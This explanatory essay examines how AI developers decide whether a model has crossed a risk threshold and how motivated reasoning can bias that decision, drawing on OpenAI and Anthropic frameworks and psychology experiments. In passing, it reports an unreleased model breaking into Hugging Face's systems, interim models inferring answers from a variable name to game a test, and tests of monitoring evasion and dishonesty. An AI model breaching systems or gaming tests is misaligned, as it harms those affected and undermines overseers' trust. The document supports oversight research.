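# Telling honest AI risk threshold judgments from motivated rationalization

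## How a developer decides whether a model has crossed a risk threshold

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, counted eleven other companies that had since adopted similar frameworks. California, New York and the European Union have started to require leading developers to publish such documents (Anthropic, 2026).

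A framework centers on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards or stop. The developer usually judges for itself whether a model has reached one, and its formal decision is called a threshold determination. A developer that places its model below the threshold may be right, may have made a mistake, or may have talked itself into the more convenient answer. To judge which, outsiders can examine five features of the decision: whether the developer fixed its criteria in advance, whether it applied them consistently across models, how it treated inconclusive results, whether it recorded internal disagreement, and who had the power to decide.

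### From threat scenario to consequence

Calder, a hypothetical developer, is about to release a model and has one risk threshold, which covers biological weapons. Real frameworks have more thresholds and tests, but the steps follow much the same order.

Calder begins with a threat scenario, an account of how the model could lead to serious harm. Its staff imagine someone with a little biology training who keeps failing to grow a known pathogen until the model explains what went wrong. Staff must use judgment to decide which scenarios are plausible, how much harm counts and which obstacle the model would remove. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it decided that the risks of AI persuasion did not fit its criteria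 and moved them elsewhere. Since then, no score on a persuasion test can trigger anything under the framework.

Next, the developer has to word the threshold. Calder writes that it will add safeguards before release if the model "gives meaningful help to a novice". For High, the lower of its two levels, OpenAI similarly refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to people with a basic technical background, compared with the tools available in 2021. Most of the difficulty is in the word "meaningful". If 5 novices in 100 would succeed without the model and 8 with it, neither wording settles whether that counts as meaningful help.

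"Meaningful help" can't be measured directly, so Calder's staff choose an operational criterion, a measurable result that they will treat as a sign that the model has crossed the threshold. They write 200 questions about failed laboratory procedures and set the cut-off at 60 percent correct, a score that only the best fifth of human experts reach. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the test report released with that model in September 2026, contains real cut-offs of this kind. On one virology test, 36 experts averaged 22.1 percent, and OpenAI set its cut-off at 31 percent, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. For a newer test, on how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of various mammals, OpenAI settled on a composite score of 0.75 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and wrote that setting the figure was difficult. With either method, a high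 score falls far short of showing that the model could help someone make a weapon, because a model might outscore most virologists on a written test and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory.

When testers run the test, Calder's model answers 114 of the 200 questions correctly, or 57 percent, which is six questions short of the cut-off. The score's reliability depends on how hard the testers tried to get the model to do well. The model might do better with web search or several attempts, and so might a version without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI therefore regards any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Tests can also overstate a model's ability. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, some interim versions of a model inferred from a software variable's name that each set of five candidates held exactly one right answer.

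Interpreting the results leaves the most room for judgment. Calder's model refused 12 of the questions, and the testers marked those as wrong, giving a score of 57 percent. If they mark them as right, on the theory that a determined user would get past the refusals, the score rises to 126 out of 200, or 63 percent, and the model crosses the threshold. With 200 questions, the margin of error is also about 7 points either way, so a score of 57 percent is consistent with a true ability anywhere from 50 to 64 percent. OpenAI faced the same question about refusals in practice, when it tested Astra on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge with a cut-off of 80 percent. Astra's original score was 63.33 percent, which rose to 90 percent when OpenAI counted refusals as successes. OpenAI used the higher figure, as it had for earlier models.

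The developer makes the threshold determination only at this point. Calder's safety committee can find that the model has crossed the threshold, issue a rule-out if the evidence is strong enough to say the model is below it, or make a precautionary designation, which treats the model as above the threshold because the evidence cannot rule that out. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. The framework calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so the group does not simply add up scores.

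Astra scored above the cut-off on three of the four tests for novice-level biological help, although OpenAI suspected that two of those three had become too easy to distinguish between current models. OpenAI designated Astra High as a precaution. Astra scored below the cut-off on all four tests for the more dangerous Critical level, and OpenAI concluded that it need not treat the model as Critical in biology. OpenAI's rules for this step set no number of tests that a model must pass to reach a level, so a reader of the framework could not have worked out the designation if Astra had passed only two of the four novice tests.

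If Calder finds that its model has crossed the threshold, it must spend three months on filters and security before release, whereas it can release next week if it rules this out. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. Judgments can still be too lenient at this stage, since someone has to decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI has also kept the option of using weaker safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival.

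The most serious consequence in any framework is a conditional pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing a model if it crosses a threshold before adequate safeguards exist.

### What a strict answer costs, and what outsiders can see

For Calder, six exam questions determine whether the release happens next week or three months later. Real developers face the same kind of delay with far more money at stake. In the summer of 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early tests suggested that Astra might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work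 it monitors. Mia Glaese, a safety lead at the company, said in The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI was "very far from everything running back to normal".

Anthropic reported that it introduced its stricter protections against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 at reasonable cost. But it expected that one company could not achieve some of the measures for more capable models alone, and it feared that a developer that slowed down by itself would lose ground to less careful rivals.

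A strict call also costs the developer money immediately and for certain, whereas the harm from a mistaken lenient call may come years later or never, and most of it would fall on other people. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic rewrote its framework in 2026 partly because, as the company conceded, it had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached high thresholds, which triggered very costly measures or even a pause. This is good evidence that the incentive exists, but not that the incentive affected any particular determination.

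Outsiders see mostly conclusions. OpenAI publishes the scope of its tests, their results and its reasons for releasing a model, but it may redact or summarize these to protect safety or intellectual property. For Astra, it released a summary of its internal report on safeguards. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to withhold the full report, which contains details that would help attackers, but readers cannot check the whole argument without it.

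Outside testers get more access, but seldom full access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examined whether Astra could evade monitoring, but it had limited time and could not complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent. OpenAI went further in November 2026, when it began to let four outside organizations evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, as announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Williams and Freund observed that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that independent review of its reports becomes mandatory only under narrow conditions.

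### Five histories behind the same release

Suppose Calder releases its model without the extra safeguards. Any of five histories could lie behind that.

- The lenient call may be correct. Calder's staff put the 12 refused questions to a version of the model that does not refuse. It gets 3 of them right, which brings the total to 117, or 58.5 percent. A laboratory trial with novices then shows no benefit from the model. It really is below the threshold.
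- It may be an honest error. The staff took just as much care, but their software was poor, and six months later an outside group gets 70 percent out of the same model. Theirs was still a good-faith judgment, one that weighs the evidence in the same way whichever answer it favours. Such a judgment can be wrong.
- It may be motivated rationalization, in which people's wishes steer their reasoning, often without their awareness, toward the conclusion they want. Calder's staff want to ship. When a colleague raises the 12 refusals, they look for a reason to leave them out and find a decent one: real users would meet the same refusals. Nobody looks as hard for weaknesses in the case for release. Everyone in the room believes the result.
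- It may be pretext, a stated reason that the speaker knows is not the real one. Calder's chief executive thinks the model is over the line, has a launch date to meet, and tells the public that the test was unreliable.
- Or Calder may have changed the rule and said so. It announces that 60 percent was too low a cut-off, publishes a new one of 70 percent and gives its reasons. Someone who sees only the release cannot tell this from the other cases. Someone who reads the announcement can.

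Later events don't reliably show whether a team judged a model honestly, because a team that talked itself into ruling out a risk may still be right, and a careful team may be wrong. A company's decision can also be motivated even when its testers are honest. Calder's testers could write three honest memos that disagree, and an executive could pick the convenient one.

### Soft defection and open revision

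Soft defection means escaping a commitment by reinterpreting its terms instead of openly breaking or revising it. Calder would be doing this if it kept "meaningful help to a novice" in its framework but began to read "novice" as someone who has never set foot in a laboratory, so that help to a biology student no longer counted. The public would still see the old promise, but it would no longer bind Calder to much. People can arrive at such a reading cynically or through a rationalization they sincerely believe. Some reinterpretation is legitimate, because vague words need interpreting and a second reading can be better than the first. A new reading is suspicious when it appears just as the old one would have become burdensome, and when the developer does not announce it.

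When Anthropic explained its 2026 policy revision, it wrote that it could have defined the safeguards for its higher levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It chose to change the policy publicly instead. Williams and Freund thought this was better than keeping the pause commitment and then relying on its escape clause, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. They argued that relying on the clause would have rewarded the company for claiming that its model added little risk even when it added a lot.

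When a developer revises a rule openly, critics have a dated text to dispute, which they lack in cases of soft defection. The revision can still be a bad decision. Williams and Freund expected Anthropic's change to make the company more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other developers would use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also noted that some people had lost trust in Anthropic, which had let its pause commitment look more binding than it was. A developer that openly rewrites every rule shortly before following it would require a sacrifice is candid, but its commitments provide very little assurance.

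### The commitments in late 2026

Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitment on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at acceptable levels. It now commits to a shorter list of measures regardless of what its rivals do, including its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, and recommends the more demanding ones for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months.

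OpenAI's framework of April 2025 still requires the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical level in any of the three kinds of risk it tracks, until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote at the time that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it had not done so when *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, placed Astra at Critical in cybersecurity under the existing definition. OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development, and it released the model two days later.

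Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had begun rewriting its Preparedness Framework, but no new version had come to light by early December. In May, OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document about legal compliance in which it still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The April 2025 wording is therefore still the latest known text of the promise. Under that wording, the duty to halt ends once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI itself judges whether they are adequate.

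## Why a biased judgment can feel honest

A developer that judges its own models and safeguards can reach the convenient answer without lying. Psychologists have studied for decades how people come to believe what suits them, which they call motivated reasoning. Their experiments mostly involve lawsuits, company valuations and small sums of money. Those described here show that people notice little of this bias in themselves, but none involved an AI developer, so the bias at a real company could be larger or smaller.

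### How a preference enters the reasoning

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished accuracy goals from directional goals. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, and pick the methods that seem best for finding it, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer and pick the methods most likely to produce it.

In Kunda's account, people can't simply decide to believe what they like. They try to build a case that would convince a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they succeed. But their wishes affect where they look for evidence. Someone who hopes to do well at university may remember past successes more readily than failures, and may work out a theory of why their personality suits academic life. Each memory can be accurate, but the person doesn't realize that a different wish would have brought other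 memories to mind, perhaps enough to support the opposite conclusion.

People also hold unwelcome findings to a stricter standard. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich observed that we ask "can I believe it?" about a conclusion we like and "must I believe it?" about one we don't. We can therefore accept a welcome conclusion because of one decent argument and reject an unwelcome one because of one decent objection. Calder's model scored 57 percent on a test with a cut-off of 60, and the staff accepted the result. Had it scored 63, they might have gone back through the questions and found several with ambiguous wording. Those flaws would have been real, but the test had the same flaws when the model scored 57, and the staff didn't look for them then.

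Stopping early can bias the result in a similar way. Suppose the model's true ability sits exactly at the cut-off, so that each run of the test has an even chance of scoring below it. If Calder's staff keep rerunning the test with fresh questions until a score falls below the cut-off, they have an 87.5 percent chance of a reassuring result within three runs, even though they could defend every run.

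The need for a presentable case also limits bias. Kunda noted that strong arguments often force people to accept conclusions they dislike. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could hardly argue that its models posed no serious cybersecurity risk. Both impartial staff and staff who would have much preferred another answer could therefore be expected to place Astra at Critical, as OpenAI did.

Wanting to be accurate helps under some conditions. In studies that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgments to others were less prone to several common errors. The effect disappeared if they learned they would have to justify their judgments only after they had seen the evidence. Time pressure made some of the errors worse. If Calder's chief executive waits until the safety committee has seen the scores to say that it will have to defend its decision in public, the warning may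 do little good.

Careful analysis doesn't reliably protect against bias either. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, law professor Dan Kahan explained that people's goals can steer slow, systematic thinking as well as gut reactions, and that expert scientists are sometimes prone to this.

### The same lawsuit from two sides

Some of the best experiments keep the evidence the same and change only when people learn which side they are on. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes one from 1995, in which Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer gave pairs of people 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Each person guessed how much the judge had awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000, and said what a neutral party would think fair. The pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement.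 Every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees, and if they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

Some pairs learned their roles before they read the testimony, and others only after they had read it and made their guesses, but everyone knew their role by the time they negotiated. The pairs who knew their roles from the start more often failed to settle. Both groups had the same papers and the same stakes, so ordinary hard bargaining can't explain the difference. The researchers had expected this because they thought it was easier for people to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they had already made.

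*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Settlements again became rarer when people knew their role first, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favored the hypothesis of no effect. People's self-serving weighting of the legal arguments accounted for all of the smaller effect. Hippel and Hoeppner called the replication successful, which is generous because only the direction of the original result held up.

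Selective memory may be one source of the bias. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, ran simulated labor negotiations and found that negotiators remembered more of the facts that favored their own side. Giving them more background information made their judgments of fairness more biased. A longer test report may therefore fail to settle an argument, because it gives each side more material to select from.

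*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania that found a similar bias in which other districts each side considered comparable to its own. Since this was a survey and not an experiment, some negotiators may simply have chosen their comparisons for tactical reasons. AI developers also choose a comparison when they ask how much help a model gives "compared with existing tools". OpenAI narrowed that choice for its High level by fixing the comparison at the tools of 2021.

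A small change in procedure can reduce the bias. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the motorcycle case to 49 pairs of business students and asked the students in 23 of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. One of those 23 pairs failed to settle (4 percent), compared with nine of the other 26 (35 percent). The average gap between the plaintiff's and the defendant's guesses about the award was $4,676 in the pairs that listed weaknesses and $21,783 in the others. The sample was small, and the instructions practically told the students that their expectations were too optimistic, so some may have just gone along with the hint.

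Warning people about the bias did not work in earlier research that Babcock and colleagues described. People who learned about it expected to see it in their opponent but thought they were immune. Giving all of a developer's staff a course on cognitive bias may therefore not help. Requiring them to write down the case against release is more promising.

### The room that vague rules leave

In *Elastic Justification*, Hsee (1996) distinguished the factors people think they should consider from those they want to consider but know they shouldn't. Hsee argued that these illegitimate factors have more influence when the legitimate ones are vague. At Calder, the test score is a legitimate factor and the launch date is not. If the rule is "add safeguards at 60 percent, counting refusals as correct", the launch date has almost no room to affect the decision. If the rule is "add safeguards if the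 model gives meaningful help", staff who are thinking about the launch can set a high bar for "meaningful" without acknowledging, even to themselves, that the date influenced them.

Noisy tests have the same effect as vague words. Calder's 57 percent has a margin of error wide enough to include both a comfortable pass and a clear failure. Both readings are defensible, so a preference is enough to decide between them. Real tests leave this much room too. On the practical laboratory test, Astra's refusals could be counted strictly or leniently, and OpenAI chose the stricter count. The fact that a lenient reading is possible is therefore not evidence that a developer used it.

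People also take advantage of uncertainty when their own money is at stake. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Kuang, Dana and Weber had participants divide money with someone else. According to Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), participants could take $6 and leave the other person $1, or take $5 and leave $5. Most chose the even split. In another version, two people made the choice together, and each was much more likely to pick the unequal split, which happened only if both picked it. Shared responsibility may explain this better than uncertainty does, since neither person alone could be blamed for the result.

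In a version closer to safety testing, participants could find out for free how their choice would affect the other person. Many chose not to, and fair behavior declined. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed this in a double-blind experiment with controls for other explanations. Calder could likewise find out by putting the 12 refused questions to a version of the model that doesn't refuse, which would take an afternoon. If nobody suggests this, everyone can avoid dealing with the answer and still say truthfully that they had no evidence of a problem.

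*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* argues that a person can hold on to a biased belief much more easily when all their peers share it. Calder's testers, managers and committee members work in the same building toward the same launch, so someone who checks a doubtful reading with a colleague is likely to hear that it sounds fine.

### When accuracy pays

If people knew they were shading their judgments, they could stop when they had a reason to. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this in three experiments. The first involved 139 professional auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The company's auditors approved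 its accounting 29 percent of the time and the investor's auditors 21 percent. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Eight percentage points is a modest effect, but the auditors had good reasons to be careful. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

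Moore and his coauthors paid for accuracy only in the other two experiments, which used members of the public. In each, 112 people worked in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. They all read the same information about a company. The agents first advised their clients, then estimated the company's value in a report that only the experimenter would see. An agent earned an extra $3 if the estimate was within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by a panel of eight professors. In the second experiment, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents valued it at $9.8 million.

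The agents knew that their role had affected their estimates, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by an average of $130,000, but those estimates were about $4.2 million below the panel's. They were also overconfident. In the third experiment, 57 percent of agents bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the panel's figure, but only 25 percent were right.

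Two of the researchers' predictions failed. Agents whose pay depended on the sale price were not significantly more biased in private than agents on a fixed fee, and agents who had got to know their clients were not significantly more biased than those who hadn't. If the same holds at AI companies, taking away evaluators' shares and bonuses would not be enough to make them impartial, because working for one side can bias people who gain nothing by it. Given these results, wishes may not have caused the bias at all. Moore and colleagues discuss the possibility that an agent who has just spent time on the seller's arguments will remember them more easily, with or without a stake in the outcome. For an outsider who has to rely on the estimate, the cause makes little practical difference, since the estimate is wrong either way and the person who made it can't tell.

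### When uneven scrutiny is reasonable

The most serious objection to this research dates from the 1970s. Critics argued that in every supposed case of motivated reasoning, people reached flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible, not because they wanted to believe them. Kunda reported that some theorists had given up on settling the dispute, at least for studies of how people explain their successes and failures.

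The objection is especially strong when the evidence of bias is that someone checked bad news harder than good news. Suppose Calder's staff have sound reasons to think there is only a 5 percent chance that their model is above the threshold. Their test has a 10 percent chance of being broken. When it works, it flags 90 percent of models above the threshold and 5 percent of those below it. When it is broken, it flags half of all models at random. If the test flags their model, there is a 38 percent chance that the test is broken. If it doesn't, the chance is only 6 percent. An honest team should therefore check the test much harder after a flag. A team that started out 95 percent sure the model was above the threshold should check it much harder when the model isn't flagged.

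So uneven scrutiny alone doesn't prove that someone is biased. The objection applies less to the bargaining experiments, because the researchers assigned roles at random and the two sides had no reason to start with different beliefs about the case. The experiments show that being on one side can produce bias, but they can't show that it did so in any particular company.

Within a company, a team's response to surprising good news is more informative. Suppose Calder's previous model scored 55 percent and its larger, newer one scores 40. That would be convenient for the launch but very odd. A team that scrutinizes any surprising result would suspect a fault in the test, while one that scrutinizes only inconvenient results would accept the score. A team's initial optimism may itself come from earlier wishful thinking, but a team that wrote down its estimate and reasons before testing can more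 easily show otherwise.

### What sincerity is worth as evidence

Outsiders often ask whether the people at a company really believe what they say. The answer helps detect pretext but does very little to separate good-faith judgment from motivated rationalization. Suppose 95 percent of good-faith judges and 90 percent of motivated ones seem sincere. An observer who considers the two types equally likely, then meets a judge who seems sincere, should raise their confidence in good faith from 50 percent to just over 51 percent.

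A reputation for honesty has the same weakness. It is a reason to expect that someone won't say what they believe is false, but a person engaged in motivated reasoning believes what they are saying. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" in explaining why professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. A safety researcher who looks for bias in their own motives and finds none is in much the same position as the agents who thought they were off by $130,000.

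An outsider can still examine the process by asking whether Calder looked for faults in the test before or after it saw the score, whether anyone had the job of arguing that the model was dangerous, and why nobody ran the easy test on the 12 refused questions. The answers can show whether the procedure gave a preference much chance to affect the result, though they can't show what anyone was thinking.

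The developers' critics have motives too. A rival gains if regulators delay Calder's model, and a campaigner who has warned for years about reckless companies may find it hard to accept that one of them made a careful decision. A strict judgment can also benefit the developer, because announcing that a model is dangerous advertises its capabilities. Kahan warned in Discover about people who see motivated reasoning only in those who disagree with them. A critic who objects to how Calder counted refusals can guard against this by asking whether they would have objected to the same count if it had put the model over the threshold.

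## Fixing the criteria before the results are known

If Calder's staff had written down how to count the 12 refused questions before they ran the test, nobody would need to wonder whether the launch date had swayed them.

Scientists who pre-register a study commit to a question, a method and a way of interpreting the results before they collect any data. Medical researchers have long registered drug trials this way, and psychologists took up the practice after many of their published findings failed to replicate. Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes one large project in which 97 percent of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36 percent of the replications did.

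For an AI developer, pre-registration means writing down its operational criterion, and everything needed to apply it, before anyone knows the model's score.

### A good entry and a vague one

Here are two entries that Calder could have written for its biological threshold.

| | Vague entry | Good entry |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Ability to help with laboratory work | The 200-question troubleshooting test, with written answers and a fixed answer key |
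| Cut-off | Performance that raises serious concern | 120 or more correct: above the threshold. 106 or fewer: below it |
| Testing effort | Thorough testing | Web search on; 40 hours of prompt-writing on separate practice questions, then one scored run; refused questions go to a copy of the model that doesn't refuse |
| Ambiguous results | We will weigh all the evidence | 107 to 119 correct: treat the model as above the threshold unless a trial shows that it raises novices' success rate by less than 5 points |
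| Decision-maker | Leadership | The safety committee, by recorded vote |

The lower figure is 106 because the test's margin of error is about 7 points, and 53 percent is the highest score that leaves 60 percent outside that margin.

Under the good entry, Calder must add its safeguards or wait for the trial, because the model's total is 117 with refused questions included. The vague entry would let Calder either release the model or hold it back without breaking its commitment. The disadvantage of the good entry is that Calder loses the months the trial takes even if the model really is below the threshold.

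The entry has to fix the test's format because the format can change the result. When OpenAI tested its o3 model on virology problems in 2025, it used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. o3 scored 59 percent, the same as the older o1. The test's makers later recommended a harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer, and there o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, use the case to show how much a reader can miss. OpenAI could not have followed the later recommendation, but a developer that had both results could report either progress or none.

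Testing effort leaves even more room for discretion. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull later estimates toward it. The versions varied in details such as the language model, the instructions and the treatment of outlying answers. Some showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed a strong effect in the opposite direction. A safety test with a fixed answer key leaves fewer choices open, but rerunning a model takes seconds and costs pennies, so testers can still try many set-ups and report only one. Vaccaro therefore wants researchers to register the exact model version, the full prompts, the limits on computing and retries, and the rule for refused answers.

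### When to write it, where to lodge it and how to change it

Writing the criteria "before the result" is hard because Calder's staff test unfinished versions of a model for months and know how the last model scored. Vaccaro's template addresses this by requiring researchers to disclose their trial runs. If an early version of the model has already scored 49 percent, Calder's entry should likewise include that score.

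A document kept only in a company's own files is weak evidence that the criteria came first, since the company could have written it after seeing the results. The simplest solution is to publish it beforehand. If the details would help an attacker, the developer can instead file the document with an outside body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, or publish a hash, a short code computed from the text that anyone can later check against the full document. A published hash proves that the text existed by a certain date, but the developer could have hashed several versions and later revealed only the most convenient one. An outside registrar can rule this out by counting the versions filed.

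Plans also change for good reasons, so the developer needs a log of changes. Each entry should give the date, the old and new wording, the reason, and which results the staff had seen by then. If Calder's biologists find faulty questions in March and the company adjusts its cut-off before testing the model in May, that is ordinary maintenance. If Calder makes the same adjustment in June, the day after the model scores 123, the change may still be right, but the company should have to explain why nobody looked for faulty questions earlier.

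### What early commitment does to judgment

The clearest causal evidence comes from hiring. In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) had people assess applicants for police chief. The researchers gave the applicants different strengths, such as street experience or formal education. Participants favored men by deciding that the job required whatever strengths the male applicant had, rather than by rating him as better qualified. When the job was a professorship in women's studies, participants chose criteria that favored women.

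In the last experiment, some participants committed to their hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's gender, and the discrimination disappeared among them. Because the researchers controlled who committed early, they could conclude that the commitment caused the difference. But the applicants were fictional, and nobody's livelihood depended on the choice.

The commitment worked because participants did not yet know whom their criteria would favor, but an AI developer often has a fair idea of how its model will score. If Calder expects its model to score about 57 percent, it can register a cut-off of 60, follow its own rule and still get the answer it wanted. An entry is more convincing if the developer also explains the basis for the cut-off, such as human experts' scores, and states what score it expected.

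Evidence from medicine comes from real decisions with money at stake, but it is only correlational. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Among trials published before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Registration became required around 2000, and only 2 of the 25 trials published from that year on found such a benefit. Twelve of these later trials found a benefit on some other measure of heart health, which researchers in earlier decades could have presented as the main result.

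Other things changed over the same years. For example, ordinary heart care improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to do better. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some explanations. The later trials were no more likely to compare a treatment with an active drug instead of a placebo, and industry funding made no difference. Registration probably explains part of the drop, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much.

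Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, studied a stricter arrangement called a registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before the results exist. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 percent of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 44 percent of 71 registered reports. This comparison is also correlational, because researchers choose the format themselves, and many used it to repeat findings that others already doubted. The journal's promise also removes the incentive to bury a disappointing result, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of committing to a plan.

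Registration does little if nobody compares the plan with the final report. In the COMPare project, Ben Goldacre and colleagues at Oxford took all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks and checked the reported outcomes against those the researchers had specified beforehand. In 58 trials, they found discrepancies serious enough for a correction letter. On average, researchers had added more than five outcomes per trial without saying so. The journals printed only 23 of the 58 letters, and editors at one of them disputed the project's methods. COMPare was a survey, so it can't show what effect registration has. But the team could spot the switched outcomes only because the researchers had put their original plans on record.

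### What developers' test reports reveal

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) brought the idea to AI safety testing. It is a checklist of what a developer should report about its chemical and biological tests, written in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The item on falsification requires a developer to state what evidence would have changed its conclusion about the model. For full credit, the developer must also state whether it registered those criteria beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party.

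McCaslin and colleagues supply a sample entry for an imaginary model. Its developer tells the British and American government AI institutes in advance that it will raise the model's risk tier if at least three of these are true:

- the model beats the average human expert on two or more tests;
- it raises novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage points;
- testers get past its safeguards at least 40 percent of the time;
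- internal testers see a "major" increase in threat in four or more scenarios;
- more than half of an expert panel thinks the model needs the stronger safeguards.

A reader could apply most of this sample without asking the developer what it meant, which is rare. But the sample also shows how hard such rules are to write. "Major" is as vague as "meaningful", and a model could beat the experts on every test and raise novices' success by 80 points, yet meet only two of the conditions and stay in the lower tier.

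Reed and colleagues scored three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. None stated concretely which results would have falsified its conclusions. Anthropic had published a threshold for each test, and OpenAI used indicative thresholds internally, but neither explained how the results together would lead to a different verdict. Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to the comparison, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest.

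All three scorers had helped to write STREAM, the standard they were applying, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment, and the absence of a falsification rule is easy to check. Three reports from one season can't represent the industry in late 2026, and Reed and colleagues thought that reporting was becoming more detailed. However, OpenAI's September 2026 report on Astra still had the same gap, with cut-offs but no rule for combining them. A reader also can't tell from a cut-off printed beside a score whether the cut-off was set before the score was known.

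Outsiders would struggle to run their own version of COMPare on AI tests. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 100,000 published results across all kinds of AI testing and found that 96.5 percent lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Developers' own reports were less complete than those of outside testers. Even if a developer had registered a test perfectly, a reader could seldom confirm that the developer had run that test.

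### Precise numbers and relevant ones

Safety frameworks are even vaguer than test reports. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. The industry's youth explains only part of these low scores, because a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

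More numbers would not automatically help. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), Gekker, Segal and colleagues, who design safety tests for a living, argue that a good threshold is convenient to measure, corresponds closely to the threat, and is clear enough for experts to agree on whether a model has crossed it. This is practical advice that they did not test experimentally, but it helps explain what is wrong with two very different thresholds.

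xAI, which makes the Grok models, left its cut-off for a virology test as "X%" in its February *RMF Draft* (2025). It gave 15 percent as an example and promised to choose real figures later. By August, its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) included real figures. The company would deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK and answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. Anyone with the results can quickly check whether a model meets those limits.

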